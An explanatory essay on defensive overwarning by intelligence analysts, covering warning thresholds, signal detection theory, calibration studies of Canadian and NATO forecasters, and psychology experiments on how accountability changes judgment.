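# Accountability designs against defensive overwarning by analysts

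## What is defensive overwarning, and what must a remedy change?

Defensive overwarning means warning about a threat more readily or more strongly than the evidence supports, to avoid blame if the threat turns out to be real. Most of the writing on it concerns intelligence analysts, who judge the risk of terrorist attacks, invasions and weapons programmes. But it can arise wherever someone has to say whether harm is coming and others judge the answer afterwards, as with weather forecasters, staff who sort through alerts of possible cyber-attacks, and evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. An accountability design is a set of rules about what an analyst must answer for, to whom, and with what consequences. Several designs aim to remove the reason for overwarning without giving analysts a new reason to keep quiet.

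### Four results, unequally blamed

An analyst's warning is a hit if the threat materialises and a false alarm if it does not. Silence is a miss if the threat materialises and a correct all-clear if it does not. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, the psychologist McClelland (2011) set out these four results in a table for American intelligence agencies and called the last one "correctly quiet".

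Davis (2002), a veteran CIA analyst writing for the agency's own training centre, observed that overcautious analysts are blamed for failing to warn and overeager ones are criticised for "crying wolf". He also noted that neither the CIA's analysis directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings. Without such a record, even correct warnings tend to be forgotten. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) gives the end of the Cold War as an example. American analysts had repeatedly warned of Soviet instability and correctly predicted the August 1991 coup attempt, but the apparent surprise at how the Cold War ended has obscured both facts.

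Correct all-clears earn even less credit. An essay from the Hoover Institution says that the standard intelligence success is "nothing happened", and nobody investigates who deserves the credit for that. McClelland points out that the public judges this century's intelligence agencies largely on two errors, missing the attacks of 11 September 2001 and falsely claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nobody credits them for the countries they correctly judged to have no such weapons.

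He also thinks that analysts have noticed this. In his account, terrorism analysts learned that avoiding blame for a miss matters far more than avoiding false alarms, and they learned it again after a man tried to bomb a transatlantic flight on Christmas Day 2009. He adds that analysts of weapons programmes took the opposite lesson from Iraq and may now warn too little. He offers no data for either claim. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that analysts could have a reason to overwarn, but whether they do so out of fear is an empirical question.

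### A worked example

Suppose that a missed attack costs the country 20 times as much as a false alarm. Count a false alarm as 1 unit of cost and a miss as 20, and let hits and correct all-clears cost nothing. If the probability of an attack is *p*, silence has an expected cost of 20*p* and a warning has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Warning is the cheaper choice when 20*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. In general:

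warning threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The rule is standard in other fields that issue warnings. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) base weather warnings on it at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to cyber-attack alerts, with a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

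The same formula can be applied to the blame an analyst faces. If superiors blame the analyst 100 times more for a miss than for a false alarm, the threshold that minimises expected blame is 1/101, or about 1%. Between 1% and 5%, warning is better for the analyst but worse for the country, and a warning in that band is defensive overwarning. If the analyst warns of a hundred threats that each have a 3% probability, about 97 warnings will be false alarms, with a loss to the country of 97 units. Silence on all hundred would have been better for the country, with about three misses and a loss of 60 units. But the analyst can expect 300 units of blame for silence and only 97 for warning, so he or she warns.

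Only the ratio of the two penalties matters here, so an agency that halves the blame for every kind of error leaves the analyst's threshold unchanged. To raise the threshold from 1/101 to 1/21, the agency would have to cut the blame for a miss to a fifth of its current level, multiply the blame for a false alarm by five, or find a way to reward the all-clear.

The example leaves out that precautions cost money even when the threat is real and rarely prevent all of the harm, so real thresholds would differ. It also leaves out self-negating warnings, which lead to action that prevents the event and so look like false alarms afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite the Y2K bug as a case that people still argue about. Where observers count successful warnings as false alarms, analysts have a reason to warn *less*, which works against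 the pressure to overwarn in the example.

An analyst who believes the risk of a catastrophe is 5% but reports 40% has overwarned. An analyst who reports the 5% has not, even if the government then takes precautions, which may be sensible at that level of risk. Inflating the estimate does damage that a low threshold for action does not, because different users of the same estimate have different thresholds. An embassy that can easily tighten its security should perhaps act at 2%, while an evacuation might be worth ordering only above 20%. Both users can choose correctly if they are told 5%, but a report of 40% leads both to act, so the analyst has in effect made the evacuation decision for someone else, and made it wrongly.

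Some analysts would defend inflating their estimates with what Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. They would argue that underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one that exaggeration is reasonable if it is the only way to get the right policy. But this counts the harm from each error twice, once in the analyst's estimate and again in the user's threshold for acting. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney held that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. In a companion article, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers reply that politicians with such a view are free to argue for it in public but should not press analysts for higher estimates.

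### Moving along the curve, and lifting it

Signal detection theory grew out of military work on spotting aircraft on radar. It measures separately how well someone can tell threats from non-threats and how much evidence they want before raising the alarm, which a raw count of errors mixes together.

If an analyst could place all the evidence about a country on a single scale from reassuring to alarming, countries that are not building nuclear weapons would form a bell-shaped spread towards the reassuring end, and countries that are building them would form a second bell towards the alarming end. The two bells would overlap, since some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones hide their work well. The analyst would then draw a line on the scale and warn about every country beyond it. The hit rate is the share of guilty countries beyond the line, and the false-alarm rate is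 the share of innocent ones. Moving the line towards the reassuring end raises both. Because the bells overlap, no line avoids all errors, and moving it only trades missed weapons programmes against false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible position of the line. Guessing falls on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The better the analyst's discrimination, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner (all hits, no false alarms). A common measure of discrimination is d′, the distance between the centres of the two bells in standard deviations. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who take the same memory test. One scores 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other 98% and 50%. The first has a higher percentage of correct answers (84% against 74%),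 but both have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in where they drew the line.

The blame example fits into this picture once it has a base rate, the share of all cases in which the threat is real. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) stress that nobody can decide where to draw the line on the evidence without one. Suppose that an analyst with a d′ of 2 reviews 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. To push a 1% base rate above the country's threshold of 1/21, the evidence has to be about five times likelier to come from a real threat than from a harmless case. To push it above 1/101, evidence that fits both equally well is enough. The results are these:

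| | Warning above 1/21 | Warning above 1/101 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 58 | 84 |
| Misses | 42 | 16 |
| False alarms | 356 | 1,583 |
| Cost to the country, in units of one false alarm | about 1,200 | about 1,900 |

The frightened analyst catches 26 more threats but raises 1,227 more false alarms, or about 47 for each extra threat caught, when the country was willing to accept 20. Both analysts are on the same curve, with a d′ of 2. If better sources or methods raised d′ to 3, an analyst could keep the false alarms at 356 and catch about 88 of the 100 threats, which is more than the frightened analyst catches.

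False alarms will far outnumber hits even when nobody is overwarning. At the country's preferred threshold, there are about six false alarms for every hit. McClelland makes the same point with a drug test that detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. In a company of 1,000 where 2% of the staff use drugs, only 19 of the 68 people the test flags are users. So evidence that most terrorism warnings are false alarms does not show that anybody lowered a threshold out of fear.

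### The threshold-shifting cycle

Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to describe how repeated scandals affect an intelligence agency. After a miss, critics attack the agency for failing to connect the dots, and it lowers its threshold for warning. This produces more false alarms, and the agency gets a reputation for crying wolf. It then raises the threshold to repair its reputation, which makes another miss more likely. They call this the beta-shift cycle, after the symbol for the threshold in signal detection theory, and they call the politics that drives it "accountability ping-pong". The cycle makes the agency no better at telling threats from non-threats. Tetlock and Mellers write that unless a system of accountability changes how analysts process information, or what information they process, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors".

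The evidence for the cycle is solid for individuals but anecdotal for institutions. McClelland cites experiments in which people shifted their thresholds when the experimenters changed the penalties for misses and false alarms. His institutional evidence includes two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The missed attacks of 2001 and the false alarm over Iraqi weapons make a similar pair. McClelland presents the link as reasonable speculation, and it cannot be much more than that, since an agency with a fixed threshold would also sometimes make two opposite errors in a row. Tetlock and Mellers likewise describe every curve except the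 diagonal in their graph of the losses from ping-pong as "purely speculative", and nobody knows how far real agencies are from the best accuracy attainable.

Moving the threshold can reduce the harm from defensive overwarning even if the analysis gets no better. In the table above, moving it from 1/101 back to 1/21 cuts the country's losses by more than a third with no gain in accuracy. The cycle is futile because each shift is a reaction to the last scandal. Tetlock and Mellers grant that matching analysts' thresholds to the ones the organisation wants can have value, though they treat this as a separate job from improving forecasts. They also warn that analysts who see the shifts as political fashion may stop thinking hard. A remedy for overwarning has to get the threshold right and hold it there, and should at least not make the analysis worse.

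Analysts under this kind of pressure can also protect themselves by making claims that no one can check. McClelland searched unclassified American intelligence estimates and found that they seldom used the official vocabulary of likelihood but often used "could". An estimate that something could happen protects the analyst whether or not it happens. It also makes overwarning impossible to detect, because it gives no probability to compare with events.

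### What there is to measure

When analysts state probabilities as numbers, two separate qualities of their forecasts can be measured. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events that an analyst puts at 20% should happen. *Discrimination* is the tendency to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average is well calibrated but has no discrimination. An analyst who exaggerates every risk in proportion, turning 1% into 8% and 5% into 40%, loses no discrimination, because the ranking of threats stays the same, but is badly calibrated.

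The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 100 threats each have a 5% chance and five materialise, an analyst who said 5% each time scores 0.0475, while one who said 40% scores 0.17. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

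Scoring probabilities exposes exaggerated numbers, but not a warning threshold that is too low. An analyst who believes 3%, writes down 3% and sounds the alarm anyway is perfectly calibrated and gets the best Brier score possible for an honest forecast. A threshold that is too low can be detected only if someone stated the threshold in advance. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, note that where the criteria for a warning are vague, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warnings, and nobody can properly evaluate either of them later.

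Scores matter to analysts only if analysts are accountable for them. Under *process accountability*, an analyst answers for how they reached a conclusion. The American intelligence standards of 2007 mostly emphasize process. They call for analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumption and argue logically. They also include accuracy, with caveats about how hard it is to establish. Under *outcome accountability*, an analyst answers for whether the conclusion proved accurate. *Hybrid accountability* covers both process and outcome, with a stated weight for each.

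### Three things a design can alter

A remedy can work on what overseers judge, on how they score it, and on who sets the threshold.

Overseers may judge an analyst's method, results or both, and it also matters which results they review. Overseers who review forecasts only after a disaster see only misses, which almost automatically produces the asymmetry in the worked example. Reviewing every forecast, including the hundreds of uneventful ones, at least gives analysts a chance to get credit for correct all-clears.

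The scoring method can create a bad threshold even when nobody fears blame. Taggart and colleagues worked out how a weather forecaster who cared only about the score would behave. The best strategy is always to warn if the measure is the share of events that had a warning, and never to warn if it is the share of warnings that proved false. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology sets annual targets on both for its fire-weather warnings, so a forecaster trying to meet them might begin the year by warning at a probability of about 30% and, with plenty of hits but too many false alarms, finish it by warning only of near certainties. With the Gerrity score, which some meteorologists recommend, the best strategy for a simple yes-or-no warning is to warn whenever the probability exceeds the event's base rate. The formula looks neutral, but for an event with a base rate of 1% it rewards warning above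 1%, practically the same threshold that hundredfold blame produced in the example.

Analysts have no special authority to set the warning threshold. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, calls the acceptable trade-off between misses and false alarms in aviation security an inherently subjective value judgment. Taggart and Wilke want weather services to set their criteria with the people who use the warnings. Tetlock and Mellers want managers to tell analysts explicitly how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss, with different numbers for rare catastrophes and everyday events.

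Getting such an answer may be the hardest part. Tetlock and Mellers observe that few politicians want to be on record as tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance requires analysts to warn about everything. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies offer overseers several scores that weight misses and false alarms differently, so that overseers choose the weights and analysts estimate only the probabilities. If an overseer declines to choose, the analyst will replace the 20 in the worked example with whatever number feels safe.

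## Do analysts overwarn because they fear blame?

An analyst who fears blame for missing a threat can exaggerate it. The analyst can also avoid blame by keeping every estimate close to 50%, so that no outcome makes the analyst look badly wrong, or by writing that something "could" happen, which can't be checked. McClelland often found "could" in American estimates. These three practices distort estimates in different ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of another.

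### Telling inflating, hedging and vagueness apart

Suppose that an analyst privately gives one attack a 10% chance and another a 90% chance. The reports might look like this:

| Response to blame | Report on the unlikely attack | Report on the likely attack | What a long record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating | 25% | 97% | Threats materialise less often than the forecasts imply, at every level of probability |
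| Hedging | 25% | 75% | Unlikely threats materialise less often than the forecasts imply, and likely ones more often |
| Vagueness | "could happen" | "could happen" | Many judgments that nobody can score |

An analyst who inflates estimates and one who hedges toward 50% can give the same probability for an unlikely attack. To tell them apart, a researcher needs forecasts of likely threats too, because a hedger understates those. The average forecast across all threats also helps, since inflation pushes it above the share of threats that happen, whereas hedging leaves it about right if likely and unlikely threats are equally common.

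None of these patterns would reveal a motive, because an analyst may overstate a threat after honestly misreading the evidence. To show that fear is responsible, a researcher would have to compare similar forecasts made when analysts faced more or less blame, and ideally find out what the analysts privately believed.

### The Canadian forecasts

The most detailed record of working analysts' forecasts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked the outcomes of forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes directed the analysts' division, and Mandel recalled in *Policy Options* (2014) that Barnes was already tracking outcomes when they met. The division used a fixed vocabulary in which "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. Internal versions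 of the reports included the numbers, but the finished versions contained only the words.

The internal reports held 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. The rest were explanations, or predictions that depended on something else happening first. Analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of the plain forecasts. Two experts from outside the division judged whether each event had occurred. They could give a clear answer in about 80% of cases, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked. Mandel and Barnes dropped the unclear cases and another 48 that were team forecasts or had missing data, which left 1,514 to analyse.

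The forecasts were very accurate, with 94% on the correct side of 50%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination, was 0.940, compared with 0.5 for guesswork. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.074. Giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that occurred would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered that figure by 0.182, and their calibration errors raised it by 0.016.

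The analysts showed almost no inflation on average, as their mean forecast differed from the share of events that occurred by only about 0.6 percentage points. But they were underconfident, with probabilities about 7.6 points too close to 50%. The typical gap was 10.6 points on questions that expert raters classed as harder and 4.4 on easier ones. It was 7.1 points on questions more important to policy and 4.4 on the rest. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would occur from those that would not, but they were no less underconfident.

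The analysts' underconfidence on hard questions is surprising, because people are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It was greatest for forecasts below 50%, so when analysts judged an event unlikely, they tended to give it too high a probability. Even so, few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, where Mandel and Barnes would have expected a cluster if the analysts had only been cautious.

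### From hedging to overwarning

The timid forecasts below 50% don't show that analysts overwarned, because an "event" in the Canadian data could be a threat or the absence of one. One forecast gave a 90% chance that distrust would keep a country and a group from forming a stronger alliance. The coders also counted both "President X will be elected" and "President X will not be elected" as events. The figure of 0.240 implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the events occurred, far more than anyone would expect from a list of possible attacks. An analyst who said 25% about attacks that happened 10% of the time would have overwarned, but if the unlikely events on hard questions were mostly ceasefires, the analysts were too hopeful about them.

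For the same reason, the near-zero average does not rule out inflation. Suppose an analyst overstates the chance of each of 100 attacks by 5 points and understates the chance of each of 100 ceasefires by as much. The average error is zero, even though every forecast is alarmist.

No one varied how much blame the analysts faced. The importance of a question is a stand-in for blame, but important questions may differ from unimportant ones in many other ways. A gap between forecasts and how often the events happened does not show that analysts wrote down something they didn't believe. Mandel and Barnes describe underconfident analysts as those who "discriminate better than they think they can", which would make underconfidence an honest mistake.

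### Accountability and its rivals

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical officials, whereas the political experts in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study forecast anonymously and were overconfident. The explanation fits the finding that caution was greatest on hard and important questions, where a mistake would presumably do an analyst the most harm. But difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

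Fear of blame could also explain hedging. But an analyst who says 75% when the evidence for an attack supports 90% gains no protection against blame for a miss. If analysts mainly fear misses, they should raise their estimates of likely threats too, or at least not lower them. A general fear of being wrong in either direction fits the Canadian pattern better than the worked example's greater fear of misses.

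In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published alongside the study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worry that the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0 or 0.01. Most forecasts (59%) covered less than six months, while many in Tetlock's study covered five years or more. Tetlock and Mellers belonged to the research group that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and that group's best teams got similar Brier scores on time frames like the Canadian ones. If the Canadian questions were all fairly easy, earlier research would predict general underconfidence. Mandel himself remarks that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.

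This does not explain why the analysts hedged more on the harder questions. Tetlock and Mellers object that the raters judged difficulty after the event, when hindsight could have influenced them. But in the simplest case, where raters called a question hard because the analyst got it wrong, the hard questions should have shown overconfidence instead. The raters could have produced the pattern by treating an analyst's hesitation as a sign of difficulty, but there is no evidence that they did.

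Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), tested the easy-question explanation on a larger set of forecasts, which were expressed in words that the researchers translated into numbers. The analysts were again accurate and underconfident in the 2,013 forecasts that the researchers could code. They were just as skilful on the key judgments, the headline conclusions of a report, as on the rest. Forecasts of near certainty, which ought to be on the easy topics, were worse than the others at separating events that happened from those that did not. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found underconfidence whether or not analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts, so attaching numbers does not seem to have caused it. But all of these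 forecasts came from intelligence produced by or for one government, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends to other governments.

The result that fits the accountability explanation least well comes from an experiment that largely removed accountability. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, asked 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of large cities, before and after a commercial training course. They reasoned that analysts may dilute their certainty at work to avoid blame, so they should be overconfident when there is little prospect of blame. The analysts were overconfident when asked for ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, giving ranges that were much too narrow. But on true-or-false questions they were underconfident even before training, and across the tests before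 and after it, their confidence averaged about 12 points below their accuracy. Estimating city populations is very different from intelligence work, so this does not refute the accountability explanation, but it does show that analysts can be underconfident when they have little reason to fear blame.

### Vague forecasts

About a third of the forecasts in the first Canadian study were excluded from the analysis because they contained words like "could" or "might", or were too vague for anyone to tell whether they had come true. In the follow-up, Mandel and Barnes could not code 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts (44%).

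Excluding the vague forecasts made little difference to the accuracy figures. When Mandel and Barnes treated every "could" or "might" in the first study as a forecast of 50%, the Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.097. Vagueness may matter more for readers. Mandel and Irwin found that the forecasts lose a substantial part of their accuracy if readers interpret the verbal terms in their own way. Vagueness is common and does some harm, but the studies do not establish why analysts resort to it. They may fear being caught out, but they may also be following habit or a house style, or have real doubt about what the evidence supports.

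### Correcting hedged forecasts

If analysts hedge by a steady amount, an agency can correct their forecasts without changing their motives. Mandel and Barnes tried this with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%:

corrected probability = *f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

Here *f* is the analyst's probability and *a* sets the strength of the correction. When *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change, and larger values make it more extreme. An *a* of 2.2 fit the Canadian forecasts best, turning 25% into about 8% and 75% into about 92%. This correction reduced the typical gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another point on the division's own scale, reduced the gap to 4.6 points.

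The size of the correction shows that hedging can do the same damage as deliberate inflation. The embassy in the earlier example should evacuate only if the probability is above 20%. It would evacuate on the hedged estimate of 25%, but not on the corrected estimate of 8%.

Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also point out that some readers may have learned to discount an agency's caution and would correct the forecasts a second time unless told about the change. Mandel and Barnes measured the improvement on the same forecasts they had used to choose the value of 2.2, so it would probably be smaller on new ones. The simpler version also turns 10% into zero. That hardly matters for most political events, but a government might want to act on a 1% chance of a nuclear attack, and a forecast of zero would give it no reason to.

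### Overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports nearly the opposite bias. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. About three-quarters were serving officers, and only some of the civilians came from intelligence agencies. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 assessments. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and a small share were forecasts.

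The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they claimed complete certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. The overconfidence was even greater in their forecasts, and it also appeared when officials answered in words.

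The officials also tended to judge claims true. Friedman showed this by asking some of them how likely it was that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two opposite questions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% on 244 of them. He thinks people may find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or may simply tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider.

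Analysts usually answer questions about whether something bad will happen, so if people lean towards answering yes by about 5 points, estimates of threats will be too high even in an agency that blames nobody. Friedman suggests that this bias may contribute to threat inflation, and gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. Asking "what are the tubes for?" might have served the analysts better than asking whether Iraq was building a bomb. If this bias is the cause of overwarning, changing the question would do more good than changing how agencies assign blame.

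But leaning towards "true" does not mean exaggerating danger. For example, neither answer to the question about Boko Haram and ISIS is more alarming than the other. The lean also did not make officials overstate small probabilities. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, so if those statements had described threats, the officials would have warned too little. When the Canadian analysts judged something unlikely, the probabilities they gave were too high, whereas those given by Friedman's officials were too low.

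The two studies can both be right. Friedman surveyed individuals, who answered quickly and had little at stake. Specialists wrote the Canadian forecasts, and managers and often colleagues reviewed them. Friedman suggests that officials may be instinctively overconfident and that their organisations curb this and even overcorrect it. That would support the view that accountability makes analysts hedge, but the two groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

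Whether analysts are overconfident or underconfident affects how agencies should train them. Friedman gave some of his officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not get it (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from expressing less certainty. Kelly and Mandel found that their longer course also made analysts less confident across the board. This helped with the ranges, where the analysts had been overconfident, but made their underconfidence worse on the true-or-false questions. The same lesson could easily make an already underconfident team, like the Canadian one, hedge even more.

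### Overprediction in American reports

There is less evidence from the United States, and it is mixed. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In another study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared intelligence reports with an internal prediction market on 99 questions. They had five analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimate the probabilities they implied for each question.

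These estimates showed overprediction, as events happened less often than the probabilities suggested. This is the closest thing in the field data to a sign of inflation, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, gives good reasons to doubt that it is one. The five readers had made their own forecasts before opening the reports. Those forecasts showed much the same overprediction, and their correlation with the estimates from the reports was 0.52. Readers who were better forecasters also drew better forecasts from the reports. The overprediction may therefore have come from the readers, who had no reason to fear blame for reports that other people had written.

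### Who pays for a false alarm?

The premise also rests on the assumption that misses bring more blame than false alarms, which Tetlock and Mellers state as a fact of political life. They write that a forecaster whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect public acclaim.

A former American intelligence officer takes a different view in an essay for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, arguing that a policymaker who acts on a false warning visibly and personally loses political capital and gains a reputation for crying wolf. The consequences of ignoring a true warning are spread across colleagues, predecessors and the institution. The essay's main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American intelligence agencies predicted it correctly and publicly, but governments held back their strongest sanctions until Russian forces had crossed the border.

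Neither side offers data, and they are discussing different people. After a surprise attack, investigators ask analysts why they gave no warning. After a needless evacuation, the official who ordered it has to explain the cost. Both incentives could operate at once and together make overwarning worse, because analysts who know that policymakers are reluctant to act may exaggerate to be taken seriously. Fear of blame would not be the reason for that overwarning, so it could continue even if an agency stopped blaming analysts for misses.

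### How strong is the case?

Defensive overwarning is a plausible response to the incentives, but nobody has shown it clearly in analysts' forecasts. There is much better evidence that Canadian analysts hedge and that many of their judgments are too vague to score. Fear of blame may well contribute to both, but the underconfidence in Kelly and Mandel's experiment suggests that it doesn't fully explain them.

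Overwarning could still be common despite this evidence. All of these studies examine stated probabilities, so none could detect a warning threshold that was too low. The Canadian analysts also worked on the politics of the Middle East and Africa, whereas the claim that fear of a miss drives overwarning is mainly about people who watch for terrorist attacks, who face much harsher blame.

A better test would start with a record like the Canadian one and label each event as harmful or harmless. Researchers could then compare forecasts made before and after a public scandal over a missed attack. If fear of blame causes overwarning, estimates for harmful events should rise after the scandal by more than the actual danger does, and analysts should start issuing warnings at lower probabilities.

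## How does having to justify a judgment change it?

No agency assigns blame to its analysts at random, so it is hard to tell from forecast records whether they erred out of fear or made honest mistakes. Psychologists can come closer in the laboratory by telling a randomly chosen group of participants that they will have to explain their judgments, promising the others anonymity, and comparing the two groups. "Accountability" in this research usually means only that participants expect to give that explanation. They risk little more than embarrassment, so the experiments measure the effect of having to justify a view, which may differ considerably from the effect of fearing for one's career.

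In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the best-known review of research on this question, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) examined when accountability reduces cognitive biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse, across a wide range of judgments and choices. They concluded that people are most likely to criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose opinion they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions than about any particular conclusion.

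Philip Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Some backfire, because people who think an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or stop trying.

### Conforming, self-criticism and digging in

The theory behind the list assumes that people avoid mental effort where they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks, and has not yet taken a position, can save effort by adopting the audience's view. Someone who doesn't know what the audience thinks has to imagine possible objections and prepare for them. Someone who has already taken a position will look weak if they abandon it, so they put their effort into justifying it. Psychologists call these three responses strategic attitude shifting, pre-emptive self-criticism and defensive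 bolstering.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment designed to produce all three. The 325 participants gave opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California and a nuclear weapons freeze. One group expected complete anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's politics, some believed the person was a consistent liberal, and some a consistent conservative. Within each group, some wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the others rated the policies first.

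Two coders then scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who was "of two minds", because some crimes seemed to deserve death but courts make mistakes, scored 3. A score of 5 required some account of how the competing considerations fit together. The averages came out as follows, with opinions running from 1 (conservative) to 7 (liberal):

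| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

All three responses appear in the table. Participants who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies gave more liberal opinions to a liberal and more conservative ones to a conservative. Those among them who did not know the audience's views thought in the most complex way, and their average opinion hardly changed, so there is little sign that they simply moved to the middle of the scale. Participants who rated the policies first and expected to defend their ratings had simpler thoughts than the anonymous group. Taking a position did not by itself simplify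 thinking, since the anonymous participants thought in much the same way whether they rated the policies first or last.

Conformity disappeared among participants who rated the policies before writing anything down. This surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be close to automatic. It also shrank, but did not vanish, when Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the content of the written thoughts. Participants seem to have moved toward the other person's view partly by rehearsing that person's arguments. Other shifts are only for show, such as the "elastic-band" shifts Tetlock described to Beck, in which people adopt their audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone.

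One way to detect defensive overwarning is to compare what analysts report with what they privately believe. This would catch an analyst who knowingly inflates an estimate, but not one who sincerely believes an attack is more likely after spending a week imagining the questions at an inquiry.

The effects were modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, about halfway between a one-sided view and an ambivalent one. Because opinions on capital punishment can't be scored as right or wrong, the experiment could not show whether more complex thinking is more accurate.

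### When accountability improves confidence

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task that did have right answers. Participants read a real person's responses to 16 items on a personality questionnaire and predicted that person's responses to 16 more. One group expected to remain anonymous. Another learned before reading the responses that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after reading them. The group told beforehand formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and had more appropriate confidence in them than either of the other groups.

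The timing of scrutiny therefore matters too. If the same holds for intelligence work, an agency that tells analysts about a review only after they have studied the evidence will benefit less than one that announces it at the start. Accountability also does more than make people care about the task. Tetlock and colleagues point out that making a task more important can worsen overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it.

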